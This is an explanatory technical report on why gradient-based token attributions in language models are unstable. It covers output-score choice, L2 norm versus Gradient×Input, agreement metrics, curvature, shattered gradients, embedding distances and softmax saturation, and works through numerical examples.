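# Instability of gradient-based attributions in large language models, and whether smoothing cures it

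## How gradients score tokens, and what it means for the scores to be unstable

Gradient-based attribution is a family of methods for explaining a neural network's output. For a language model, these methods give each piece of the input text a number for how much it contributed to one particular output. The resulting list of numbers is an attribution. Developers want attributions mainly for debugging. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, recall film-review classifiers that largely ignored the review once it contained a rating such as "7 / 10". A good attribution would quickly reveal that the classifier was relying on the rating.

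The scores can be unstable, changing when someone swaps a word that shouldn't matter, retrains the same model from a different random start, or, with some methods, runs the explanation again. One popular remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients over copies of the input with random noise added. How much this helps depends on which of these changes is the concern and on what the scores should show.

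### The output score

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Every entry in its vocabulary has a row of numbers in a large table, the embedding matrix, and the row for the i-th input token is that token's embedding, xᵢ. From there, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models*, set out, the layers repeatedly add to these vectors, and a final matrix turns the last one into a single number per vocabulary entry, the entry's logit z. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities for the next token:

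p(w) = exp(z_w) / Σᵥ exp(z_v)

An attribution explains one number, which the researcher has to choose. According to Ferrando and colleagues, the common choices are the logit and the probability of the predicted token. *ABLE* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used log-probabilities, which are convenient for longer answers because the log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

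The choice matters more than it may seem. Write ∇ for the derivative with respect to an input embedding. Then

∇ log p(w) = ∇z_w − Σᵥ p(v) ∇z_v, and ∇p(w) = p(w) · ∇ log p(w).

The factor p(w) is the same for every input token, so probability and log-probability rank the tokens identically. The gradient of the logit doesn't account for changes in the other logits. If a small change to some token raised all the logits equally, that token would have a large logit gradient but no effect on the probabilities.

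Bastings and colleagues found hardly any difference between simple gradient scores computed from logits and those computed from probabilities. But their classifiers had only two classes, and the probability was a sigmoid of one logit, so the two gradients differ by a positive factor common to all tokens and the rankings must agree. The rankings need not agree in next-token prediction over a large vocabulary.

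### From a gradient to one number per token

The derivative of the chosen output score S with respect to a token's embedding xᵢ is a vector gᵢ, called the vanilla gradient. It has as many entries as the embedding, often thousands. It describes the slope of S at the exact input, so if the embedding moves by a small amount δ, S changes by approximately gᵢ · δ. There are two usual ways to turn this vector into the single number per token that a reader wants.

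The first is the L2 norm, ‖gᵢ‖, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) interpret the norm geometrically, as proportional to the largest shift in the output score that a nudge of a fixed tiny length to the token's embedding could cause. Using the logit of one target word as the score, they traced the word "liberal" in a prediction by LLaMA-3.2 (1 billion parameters) to the input token "Columbia", and the alternative "conservative" to "the South".

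The second score, Gradient×Input, is the dot product gᵢ · xᵢ. It estimates how much S would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero, assuming the slope stayed constant. It equals ‖gᵢ‖ ‖xᵢ‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the gradient and the embedding. Unlike the gradient norm, it therefore depends on the embedding's length and on θ, and it can be negative.

An invented example with two-dimensional embeddings shows how far apart the two can be.

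| Token | Embedding | Gradient | L2 norm | Gradient×Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | (2, 1) | (1, −2) | 2.24 | 0 |
| film | (1, 1) | (−1.2, −0.9) | 1.50 | −2.1 |
| bad | (3, 0) | (1, 0.5) | 1.12 | 3.0 |

The L2 norm ranks "not" first and "bad" last. Gradient×Input ranks "bad" first, and if the sign is ignored, its order is the reverse of the norm's. The slope is steepest for "not", but the gradient there is perpendicular to the embedding, so shrinking the embedding has no effect to first order and the Gradient×Input score is zero. A small change in the gradient can make that score positive or negative. Changing the gradient's second entry from −2 to −1.9 or −2.1 moves the score to +0.1 or −0.1, while the norm moves only to 2.15 or 2.33.

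Bastings and colleagues show that this also happens with a real model, BERT, a text encoder that Google released in 2018 with 110 or 340 million parameters. In one film-review sentence, the token "eastwood" gets the highest score by L2 norm and the lowest by Gradient×Input.

To find out which score to believe, the researchers added shortcuts, artificial tokens that determined the label, to part of the training data. Models trained on this data classified almost every example containing a shortcut correctly, while models trained without shortcuts did no better than chance on those examples. The researchers then counted how many of the shortcut tokens each score ranked at the top. For BERT, the L2 norm ranked 87% to 100% of them at the top across nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, compared with 29% to 59% for Gradient×Input. For an LSTM, an older recurrent network, the order mostly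 reversed. Gradient×Input ranked every single-token shortcut at the top, while the L2 norm did so for only about half of the tokens in two-token shortcuts. Each figure comes from one run of one trained model, so small differences mean little, but the large ones are hard to dismiss.

A good argument for using the signed score in next-token prediction is that it can show when a token makes the correct continuation less likely. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, use the prefix "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", which a model should continue with "are". The singular names "U.S." and "Europe" favour "is" instead, and a score that cannot go below zero cannot show this. Both reductions remain in use. Liu and colleagues take norms, while Wang and colleagues ran Gradient×Input on 239 open models released between 2022 and 2025, from 70 million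 to 72 billion parameters, partly because it needs only one forward and one backward pass per sample.

### Three kinds of change

The mildest case is a slightly altered input. Ding and Koehn replace "The nun bought the son a gift because" with "The woman bought the boy a gift because". They argue that if the model predicts "she" in both, the importance of each position should stay the same. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) work with continuous inputs and define max-sensitivity as the largest distance between the attribution at an input and the attribution at any other point within a radius r of it. For text, the two tests are quite different, because a word swap moves from one word's embedding to another's, while nearly all the points in a small ball around an embedding correspond to no word.

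Retraining changes the model but not the input. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers with the same architecture, data and settings but different seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices. Both models in a pair started from the same pretrained encoder, so the seed affected only the starting values of the layers on top. This is a fairly mild form of retraining. The two models agreed on 88% to 98% of predictions, and the researchers compared attributions only on inputs where they agreed. In this report, "equivalent models" means pairs like these. Ding and Koehn made a rougher comparison between a 16-layer language model with 247 million parameters and a 4-layer model with 96 million that they trained to imitate it.

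In the remaining case, someone runs the explanation a second time on the same model and input. A plain gradient then gives the same scores, apart from rounding, because it is a fixed function of the weights, the input and the chosen output score. Its calculation draws no random numbers as long as dropout (the random switching-off of units during training) is off. Parallel hardware can add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the last digits of a floating-point sum, and the effect is larger in the 16-bit formats common for large models. These rounding differences should matter mainly for tokens whose scores nearly tie. Many systems also sample their next token, so a second run may produce a different word. The two runs would then explain different outputs, so a fair comparison keeps the target word fixed.

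Methods that sample randomly give scores that vary from run to run. SmoothGrad averages gradients over copies of the input with random noise added, and Zafar and colleagues used 10 copies. They also tested KernelSHAP, which replaces random subsets of tokens and records the output, without using gradients. For a 20-token input, their settings call for 2,088 of about a million possible subsets, and another seed would generally draw different ones. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from an uninformative input to the real one, involves no randomness if its starting point and steps are fixed.

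### Measuring agreement

Given two attributions of the same tokens, a and b, Pearson correlation multiplies each token's deviations from the two averages, adds up the products and rescales the total to lie between −1 and 1:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

Spearman correlation is the Pearson formula applied to ranks instead of scores. The two can differ widely when one token scores much higher than the rest. For example, the scores (10, 1, 2, 3) and (10, 3, 2, 1) agree on the first token but reverse the order of the others, giving a Pearson correlation of 0.92 and a Spearman correlation of only 0.2. A high Pearson correlation can therefore hide considerable reordering among the lower-scoring tokens. As a rough yardstick, the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods over four tasks in which the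 median Spearman correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. This figure measures disagreement between methods rather than the instability of a single method.

People often look only at the top few tokens, and Jaccard@25% measures how well two attributions agree on those. It is the number of tokens that appear in the top quarter of both attributions, divided by the number that appear in the top quarter of either. Zafar and colleagues compared two classifiers that differed only in their seed on a sentence praising a film as "a deftly wrought suspense yarn". Both judged it positive. The top six tokens were "substance", "rather", "at", "yarn", "coloring" and "movie" for one classifier, and "heart", "##tly", "suspense", "at", "yarn" and "def" for the other (the tokenizer splits "deftly" in two). The lists share "at" and "yarn" and contain ten different tokens in all,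 so Jaccard@25% is 2/10 = 0.20.

That is very little overlap. Two random quarters of n tokens share n/16 tokens on average and together cover n/4 + n/4 − n/16 = 7n/16, which gives a ratio of 1/7, or about 0.14. In short texts the exact average is slightly higher, 0.15 for 24 tokens. The measure is also stricter than it looks, since two top-six lists with four tokens in common score only 0.5. But it ignores order within the top quarter, so two lists with the same tokens in a different order score 1.

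Infidelity, as the term is used from here on, is the share of tokens that must be replaced, starting from the highest-scoring, before the model's prediction changes. It is measured on a single attribution, and lower is better. Zafar and colleagues measured it by replacing tokens with the "unknown" token. For BERT on short film-review sentences, the vanilla gradient needed 50% with the L2 norm and 62% with Gradient×Input, while a random order needed 61%. Gradient×Input therefore did no better than a random order on this test, which fits the planted-token result for BERT. However, a text with half its words missing is very different from the model's training data, and some flips may reflect that difference more than the importance of the words. Yeh and colleagues use "infidelity" for a different measure, the expected squared error when an attribution is used to predict how the output responds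 to a perturbation.

### Stable, faithful, plausible

The correlations and Jaccard@25% measure stability when they compare attributions from before and after a change that should not matter to the explanation. Infidelity is meant to measure faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Plausibility is often estimated by checking agreement with words that human annotators highlighted. Faithfulness has no equivalent reference answers because nobody can observe the decision process directly. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

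Stability by itself is easy to get. A method that gives every token the same score has a max-sensitivity of zero, the best possible value, but Yeh and colleagues call such an explanation vacuous. The correlations are undefined for this method, because constant scores have no variance. But a method that scored tokens purely by position, with the first token highest, would get 1 on every agreement measure after any retraining or one-for-one word swap.

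It is less clear whether instability proves a method unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg trace that inference to two assumptions in the literature: that models which make the same predictions reason in the same way, and that a model reasons similarly when it makes similar decisions on similar inputs. Neither assumption is safe. Wang and colleagues build their method on the observation that two models can give the same answer while depending on different parts of the question. If a review contains five words of praise, one model might depend on the first and a retrained copy on the last, and faithful attributions for the two should then differ. Only variation between runs on an unchanged model and input needs neither assumption, because the model's reasoning has not changed and the differences must come from the method.

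Scores can also be stable without being plausible. In one of Ding and Koehn's examples, a recurrent language model expects a female pronoun after a sentence about a grandmother and her grandson. When "aunt" and "groom" replace "grandmother" and "grandson", the vanilla-gradient scores keep roughly the same order, but they don't fit the prediction of a female pronoun in either sentence.

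## Why nearby inputs can have very different gradients

A gradient is a slope, and the slope of a function can change much faster than its value. Take

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(100x).

The function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(100x) looks like the straight line y = x on an ordinary plot, because the sine term never exceeds 0.01 in size. Its derivative, f′(x) = 1 + cos(100x), swings between 0 and 2. The slope falls from 2 at x = 0 to 0 at x = π/100, or about 0.031, while the output rises by only about 0.031.

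A slope that changes quickly can reverse the ranking of tokens in an attribution. Suppose two tokens each have a one-number embedding, and the output score is S = f(x₁) + x₂. The second token's gradient is always 1, while the first token's is 2 at x₁ = 0 and 0 at x₁ = 0.031. The ranking therefore reverses even though S barely changes. The derivatives are correct at both points, so the reversal comes from the slope of f changing over a short distance, not from a calculation error.

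### Curvature

The second derivative, or curvature, measures how fast the slope changes. Here f″(x) = −100 sin(100x), which reaches 100 in magnitude. In general, a ripple a·sin(kx) adds at most a to the output, ak to the slope and ak² to the curvature. A ripple with a = 0.0001 and k = 10,000 keeps the function a hundred times closer to the line than the first ripple did, yet the slope still swings between 0 and 2.

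With many inputs, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian, H. Its entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which the slope for input i changes as input j moves. If g is the gradient and δ a small nudge to the embeddings, then

g(x + δ) − g(x) ≈ Hδ.

For larger steps, the equation is exact if H is the average Hessian along the straight line from x to x + δ. The gradient therefore changes by at most M‖δ‖, where M is the largest factor by which the Hessian stretches any vector at any point on that line. A small change in the output does not limit M, so it constrains the slope only when the curvature is also bounded. If a function of one variable stays within ε of a straight line everywhere and its second derivative never exceeds M in magnitude, its slope stays within √(2εM) of the line's slope. For the sine example, this bound is √(2 × 0.01 × 100) ≈ 1.41, and the actual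 maximum deviation is 1.

The off-diagonal entries of H matter a good deal for text because changing one token can alter the gradient of another, unchanged token through them. Gradient×Input also varies because a token's score gᵢ · xᵢ changes with its embedding xᵢ, even when the gradient stays constant.

### Shattered gradients

Research on image and toy networks produced two influential explanations of why real networks might behave like the sine example. The earlier one is from *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, in which Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built untrained networks with random weights. Each network turned one number into another through layers of 200 rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive values through unchanged and output zero otherwise. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative drifted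 like a random walk, because moving to the next input switches only a few units on or off. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, so the derivative at one input gave almost no information about the derivative at the next, 0.016 away.

The derivative of a ReLU network is a sum over the active paths from input to output, meaning those on which every unit is switched on. Each active path contributes the product of its weights. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each of two inputs switches on half the units in every layer, and that a quarter of the units are on for both. Half the units that are on for the first input are therefore also on for the second, so after L layers the two inputs share only a fraction 1/2ᴸ of their active paths. The other paths have unrelated random weights, so the correlation between the two gradients is also 1/2ᴸ, or about one in 17 million for 24 layers.

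A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, creating a path that doesn't depend on which units are active. Two inputs share all of this path and half of the layer's own contribution, so each layer multiplies the correlation between their gradients by (1 + ½)/(1 + 1) = 3/4 instead of 1/2. After 24 layers, the correlation has still fallen to about 0.001. It falls much more slowly, roughly as 1/(β√L) over L layers, if the network also normalises the values entering each layer's branch and scales the branch's output by a factor β. For 100 layers, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.7 with β = 0.1 and 0.1 with β = 1.

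These formulas describe pairs of inputs that are fairly unrelated, with only half of their active units in common, the same overlap that coin flips would produce. As two inputs approach each other, they come to activate the same units, and the correlation between their gradients returns to 1. The evidence about close neighbours comes from the one-dimensional experiments. The analysis also applies only to random starting weights, and the researchers expect shattering to decrease during training. They saw the same effect of depth in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but there they compared gradients for different photographs.

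Transformers have residual connections around every attention and feed-forward layer, and most now normalise the input to each branch. This resembles the case in which gradients shatter slowly, so the 2017 theory gives some reason to expect less shattering in a language model than in a plain network of the same depth. However, *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), which tests its method on LLaMA 2, Mixtral 8x7B and Flan-T5, gives gradient shattering as the reason Gradient×Input is noisy in deep models, citing Balduzzi and colleagues. The paper may be right about the cause, but the result it cites is for untrained ReLU networks and can't establish the cause in a trained transformer.

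### The geometric account

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) gives a geometric explanation for trained image classifiers. All inputs that give exactly the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it, much as the steepest way uphill is perpendicular to a contour line on a map. Where the surface bends sharply, a small move along it can turn the gradient a lot without changing the output. On a circular contour of radius r, moving a distance d turns the gradient by d/r radians, so with a radius of 0.1, moving 0.1 turns it by about 57 degrees.

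Their theorem extends this to any number of dimensions. Between two points on the surface, the gradient (rescaled to length 1) changes by at most the largest curvature times the length of the shortest path along the surface. If the surface is folded, that path can be much longer than the straight line, so inputs that look almost identical may have very different gradients. The theorem requires a smooth activation function, because with ReLUs the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature is infinite.

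Rescaling the gradient does not change how tokens rank by L2 norm, because it multiplies every token's norm by the same factor. The ranking can change only if the gradient's direction changes.

Dombrowski and colleagues searched for such bends in a pretrained VGG-16 network to show that they exist in practice. For each of six attribution methods, they took 100 ImageNet photographs and used a few thousand optimisation steps to find a barely visible perturbation that would give one photograph the attribution map of another. A picture of a dog, for instance, received the map of a cat. The predicted class never changed, and the network's outputs changed by a median of around 0.001. Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients were among the methods they could manipulate this way.

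This is strong evidence that harmful directions exist, but it tells us less about how common they are, because the optimiser searched for the worst direction. A random perturbation of the same size might do far less. The bound is also only an upper limit.

More recent work on images supports the view that noisy gradients reflect the function a network has learned. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained networks that differed only in how much they rounded off the corner of the ReLU. On Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two resolutions of Imagenette, with ten seeds each, sharper corners gave grainier gradients on average. Their theory relies on neighbouring pixels having similar values, but the entries of a word embedding have no comparable order.

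### Where a transformer can bend

Current language models mostly use smooth activation functions, so ReLU kinks are not the main concern. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) took open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and other families, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and held three things constant when computing derivatives: the attention weights, the scaling factors in the normalisation layers and the nonlinear part of the activation functions. The resulting linear map reproduced the model's output for the given input with a relative error of about one in a million, so all the curvature in these models must come from the three parts he held constant. He does not measure how much each part contributes. The linear map holds only at the exact input for which he computed it, which he attributes to the model's strong nonlinearity.

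**Softmax attention.** An attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over other tokens, using weights computed by a softmax. If there are only two tokens and the first's attention score exceeds the second's by q, the first receives the weight p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᑫ), whose slope is p(1 − p). The slope is 0.25 at q = 0 but only 0.045 at q = 3, where the first token already receives 95% of the weight. Any gradient that passes through this weight shrinks in the same proportion.

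**Query-key products.** The attention score between tokens i and j is a product, xᵢᵀAxⱼ, where A is a learned matrix. Its slope with respect to xᵢ is Axⱼ, so changing one token's embedding changes the other token's gradient, which creates off-diagonal curvature. If one of the two embeddings is held fixed, doubling A doubles the greatest possible slope of p and quadruples its greatest curvature.

RMSNorm, the normalisation layer in many recent models, divides a vector by its length and multiplies the result by learned constants. The direction of a short vector is easy to change. A sideways nudge of 0.1 turns a vector of length 1 by about 6 degrees and a vector of length 0.2 by about 27 degrees. The layer's slope grows in proportion to 1/‖x‖ and its curvature in proportion to 1/‖x‖², so the gradient should change most between nearby inputs where the vectors are short. LayerNorm subtracts the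 average of the entries and then does the same division.

In Llama 3's gated feed-forward layers, each unit multiplies Swish(w · x) by z · x, where w and z are learned vectors and Swish(u) = u · sigmoid(u). When w · x is large and positive, Swish is almost linear, so the unit computes roughly (w · x)(z · x). This product is curved, so the unit's gradient varies with x wherever the unit is active, whereas a ReLU unit's gradient changes only at its kink.

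### What has been measured in language models

These formulas show that transformers can have strongly curved outputs, but not whether the curvature explains noisy token scores. Measurements so far provide only indirect evidence on that question.

Several papers study how steep attention is. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that the derivative of standard attention has no upper limit if the inputs can be arbitrarily large. Normalisation rules out such inputs in practice. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) prove in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that for inputs of limited size, the steepness grows no faster than √n, where n is the number of tokens. They also measured it on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a news dataset. In BERT it grew roughly as n^(1/4), so a text 16 times as long made a layer about twice as steep. In pretrained GPT-2 it sometimes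 grew faster than √n, apparently because the size of the normalised vectors varied with text length. But these results concern first derivatives of single layers. A steep function can have a constant gradient, so greater steepness in longer texts does not by itself make attributions less stable.

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) identify attention heads and LayerNorm as the main reasons Gradient×Input is unreliable in transformers. Their criterion is conservation, which requires the scores to add up to the model's output. LayerNorm badly violates this because stretching a centred vector hardly changes its normalised version, so the scores passed back through the layer add up to almost zero, regardless of the total coming from the layer above. Large positive and negative scores may then nearly cancel, and small input changes could plausibly upset that balance.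 However, Ali and colleagues test the sum of the scores, not whether neighbouring inputs receive similar scores.

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct measurement in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*. They estimate the Hessian of the target token's log-probability with respect to the input embeddings, and combine it with attention flow and the effect of masking each token. In a stress test on Phi-3 Medium (14 billion parameters), they added random noise to the embeddings and recorded how much the scores varied. The standard deviation was 0.087 for scores based on curvature alone and 0.025 for the full method. When they rephrased sentences from active to passive, the rankings before and after had a Spearman correlation of 0.54 for curvature alone and 0.91 for the full method. Standard deviations depend on the scale of the scores, so the rank correlations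 are safer to compare. The noise result suggests that the curvature itself varies from point to point around an input, but it doesn't show how much the vanilla gradient varies there.

*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) detects hallucinations by adding Gaussian noise to a language model's input embeddings and measuring how much the gradient's direction changes, as a substitute for curvature that takes less computation. This is close to a test of whether nearby inputs have different token gradients, but the method uses gradients with respect to the weights of the last transformer block. Those could change direction while the token gradients stayed steady, or the reverse.

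The sources of curvature in a transformer are clear from its equations, but it is still a conjecture that this curvature makes token scores noisy in large language models, or that their gradients shatter. A direct test would compare token gradients at neighbouring embeddings with almost equal outputs, then repeat the comparison with the attention weights or the normalisation factors held constant. If holding one of these constant made the gradients more stable, it would be a likely cause of the instability.

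### Words are far apart

Both the 2017 and the 2019 accounts deal with inputs that can change by tiny amounts. Brightening a pixel by one step out of 255 still gives a valid photograph. A token has no such neighbours, so changing a word means jumping from one embedding to another.

The jump between two embeddings of the same length r with cosine similarity c has length r√(2 − 2c). Even at a similarity of 0.9, this is 45% of the embedding's length. At 0.5 it equals the full length, and for unrelated, perpendicular embeddings it is 1.41 times the length. In the sine example, a step of length 1 would cross about 16 ripples, and the slope at the start would be no guide to the slope at the end.

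At this distance, the gradient can change a lot even without extreme curvature. If M = 2, a step of length 0.01 changes the gradient by at most 0.02, which would rarely matter for a gradient of length 1, but a step of length 1 can change it by as much as 2, enough to reverse it. The gradient also tends to predict the output less accurately over longer steps. Pramanik and colleagues show that when a change Δ in the embeddings restores masked tokens, the predicted change in log-probability is off by exactly ½|ΔᵀHΔ|, with H taken at some point between the two inputs. For similar curvature, doubling the step quadruples the error.

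Training a model to make good predictions does not guarantee that its gradients are meaningful. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a theorem from differential geometry which says that a function with fixed values on a surface can be extended to the surrounding space with any chosen gradients perpendicular to the surface. If real images form such a surface, a network could classify all of them correctly and still have almost arbitrary gradients in the directions that lead away from it. Text is a more extreme case. Real inputs are isolated points and every direction leads away from them, so correct outputs on real sentences do not determine the gradient at any of them. In practice, the architecture and training procedure restrict which functions a model can learn, so its gradients are unlikely to be arbitrary.

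Distance between embeddings is also a poor measure of difference in meaning. "Good" and "bad" appear in many of the same sentences, so a model may give them fairly similar embeddings, even though swapping them reverses the meaning of a review. Replacing "isn't" with "is not" preserves the meaning but can change the number of tokens, in which case the distance can't be computed position by position. A model's gradients could be steady throughout a small ball around the embedding of "film" and still be quite different when the word is replaced with "movie".

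## How saturation hides important tokens and unsettles rankings

A gradient can mislead where the output is almost flat as well as where it bends sharply. In saturation, the output or a unit inside the model has nearly stopped responding to an input, so the gradient is close to zero even though the input matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though lowering x to 0 would take the output from 1 to 0.

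Probabilities saturate because they cannot exceed 1. Suppose a sentiment classifier's logit is a sum in which the tokens "superb" and "moving" each add 4 and nothing else counts. The logit is 8, the probability of "positive" is sigmoid(8) = 0.9997, and the slope of the sigmoid there is p(1 − p) = 0.000335. Each token therefore gets a gradient score of 4 × 0.000335 = 0.00134.

| Method | Output score | Score per token |
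|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | probability | 0.0013 |
| Gradient×Input | logit | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | probability | 0.25 |

Deleting one token lowers the logit to 4 and the probability by 0.018, to 0.982. That drop is 13 times what Gradient×Input on the probability predicts. Deleting both tokens lowers the probability by 0.5. The small scores are partly right, since either word alone keeps the classifier confident. But a reader who sees two scores of 0.0013 would hardly guess that the whole prediction depends on these two words.

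This kind of saturation doesn't change the ranking, because the chain rule multiplies every token's logit gradient by the same p(1 − p). If the tokens added 5 and 3 instead of 4 and 4, their scores would be 0.0017 and 0.0010, still in the ratio 5 to 3. The shared factor doesn't affect correlations or Jaccard@25%, but it does affect measures based on raw distances, such as max-sensitivity. The slope is about 53 times as steep at a logit of 4 as at 8, so two inputs with identical rankings can have very different raw scores.

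### When rival tokens change places

In next-token prediction, the target competes with thousands of other tokens, and the ranking can then move. Start from the gradient of the log-probability of the target token y, which is ∇z_y − Σᵥ p(v) ∇z_v. The probabilities add up to 1, so ∇z_y can also be written as Σᵥ p(v) ∇z_y. The terms for y itself cancel, which leaves a sum over the rivals k:

∇ log p(y) = Σ_{k≠y} p(k) (∇z_y − ∇z_k)

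In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) derive an equivalent formula for image classifiers. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the same relation for heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients at an internal layer. Subtracting the maps for rival classes helps there because it removes image regions that support a different class.

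The sum splits into two factors:

∇ log p(y) = (1 − p(y)) · Σ_{k≠y} q(k) (∇z_y − ∇z_k), where q(k) = p(k) / (1 − p(y))

The factor 1 − p(y) shrinks all scores by the same proportion, so the ranking comes from the remaining sum, in which q(k) is rival k's share of the probability not assigned to y. These shares add up to 1 however small that probability is. If y has a probability of 0.999, a rival with a probability of 0.0006 still gets 60% of the weight.

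Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, examine the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". In their attributions, "dog" raises "barking" relative to "crying", while "stop" raises it relative to "walking". The Gradient×Input scores below for the three logits are invented to match that pattern.

| Input token | Logit of "barking" | Logit of "crying" | Logit of "walking" |
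|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 4 | 1 | 3.5 |
| stop | 2 | 1.5 | −1 |

Suppose "barking" has a probability of 0.999, "crying" 0.0006 and "walking" 0.0004. On the log-probability, "dog" scores 0.0006 × 3 + 0.0004 × 0.5 = 0.0020 and "stop" scores 0.0006 × 0.5 + 0.0004 × 3 = 0.0015. If "crying" and "walking" swap probabilities, the scores become 0.0015 and 0.0020, and the ranking reverses. The swap requires the logit of "crying" to fall by 0.41 and that of "walking" to rise by 0.41, while the probability of "barking" stays at 0.999. If "crying" and "walking" instead start at 0.0009 and 0.0001, "dog" scores nearly four times as high as "stop", and a swap still reverses the ranking.

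High confidence does not make the swap easier, because the shares q(k) depend only on the rivals' logits. The same shifts would reverse the ranking if "barking" had a probability of 0.5, but they would then move 10% of all probability from one rival to the other, which anyone comparing the two outputs would notice. At 0.999, they move only 0.02%.

Training may also constrain the order of the rivals only weakly. Lerma and Lucas show that under the usual cross-entropy loss, the slope of the loss with respect to a rival's logit equals the rival's probability. A rival with probability 0.0006 thus gets almost no correction from an example the model already predicts well. Two models trained from different seeds could therefore both rank "barking" first but put different words second, though how often this happens in practice is an open question.

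### Choosing the output score

Computing the gradient from the target's logit avoids both problems. In the example, "dog" scores 4 and "stop" scores 2 whichever rival is ahead. But adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so, as Lerma and Lucas point out, two trained networks could have identical outputs and very different logit gradients. If the word "the" added 10 to every logit in one model and nothing in another, it would have the highest logit score in the first and zero in the second. Lerma and Lucas prove that such pairs can exist but don't show how often training produces them.

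Yin and Neubig instead take the gradient of the target's logit minus the logit of one chosen rival. Any amount added to both logits cancels, and the rival is fixed, so no other token can take its place. The highlighted words still depend on which rival the researcher picks, but the choice is explicit. Naming the rival also makes the question more precise, because "Why barking and not crying?" has a different answer from "Why barking and not walking?" An ordinary log-probability score mixes the two answers in proportions the reader can't see.

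They tested this on GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion), using 12 types of sentence pairs in which a grammatical rule identifies the word that should matter, such as "teenagers" in "Many teenagers were helping themselves". Overall, the contrastive scores agreed with the rules better than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random ones. In most cases the advantage grew with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction. Agreement with a grammatical rule is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, and the experiment didn't measure stability. But it does show that ordinary scores mix several kinds of evidence, as the formula predicts.

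Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, extend the contrast to whole answers by attributing the log-probability of a preferred answer minus that of a rejected one. They do this in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and use the results to steer the models' behaviour. They choose Integrated Gradients partly because confident outputs shrink ordinary gradients. But if both answers were single tokens, the difference in log-probabilities would equal the difference in logits, so the final softmax would cancel out. With longer answers, some of the softmax's saturation can remain.

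### Saturation inside the model

The choice of output score has no effect on saturation in earlier layers, where some tokens can pass through more saturated units than others. Suppose token A has an attention score 6 above its only competitor in one attention head, and token B leads by 1 in another. The softmax gives A a weight of 0.998 and B a weight of 0.73. Suppose also that removing either token would reduce its lead to zero, and that the two weights matter equally to the output. Removing A would lower its weight by 0.50, and removing B would lower its weight by 0.23, so A is more than twice as important. But the slope of the softmax is 0.0025 for A and 0.197 for B. A first-order estimate multiplies slope by lead, which gives 0.015 for A and 0.197 for B and so ranks B far above A.

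The same example shows how a ranking can change between similar inputs. If A's lead falls from 6 to 2, its weight falls only from 0.998 to 0.88, but its estimated importance rises from 0.015 to 0.21 and overtakes B's, because the slope is steeper at the smaller lead. In the saturated region, each reduction of 1 in the lead multiplies the slope by up to e, about 2.7. The slope stays small in absolute terms, and so does the curvature, but the slope changes quickly relative to its own size. Such a change affects all tokens equally if it happens at the final output, but inside the model it affects only the tokens whose influence passes through that head.

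Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found signs of this in Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 12 billion parameters. They wanted to know which internal components cause a given prediction. The reliable method is to replace one component's activation with its value from a different prompt, rerun the model and record the change, but this takes a separate run for every component. A gradient can be used to estimate all the changes at once by multiplying the slope by the difference in activation, much as Gradient×Input does for tokens. In the 12-billion-parameter model, this estimate was far too low for many attention queries and keys, the vectors whose products give the attention scores. Many of these underestimated queries and keys could change the attention weights a great deal. Recalculating the softmax exactly, and using the gradient only for the rest of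 the network, corrected most of these errors.

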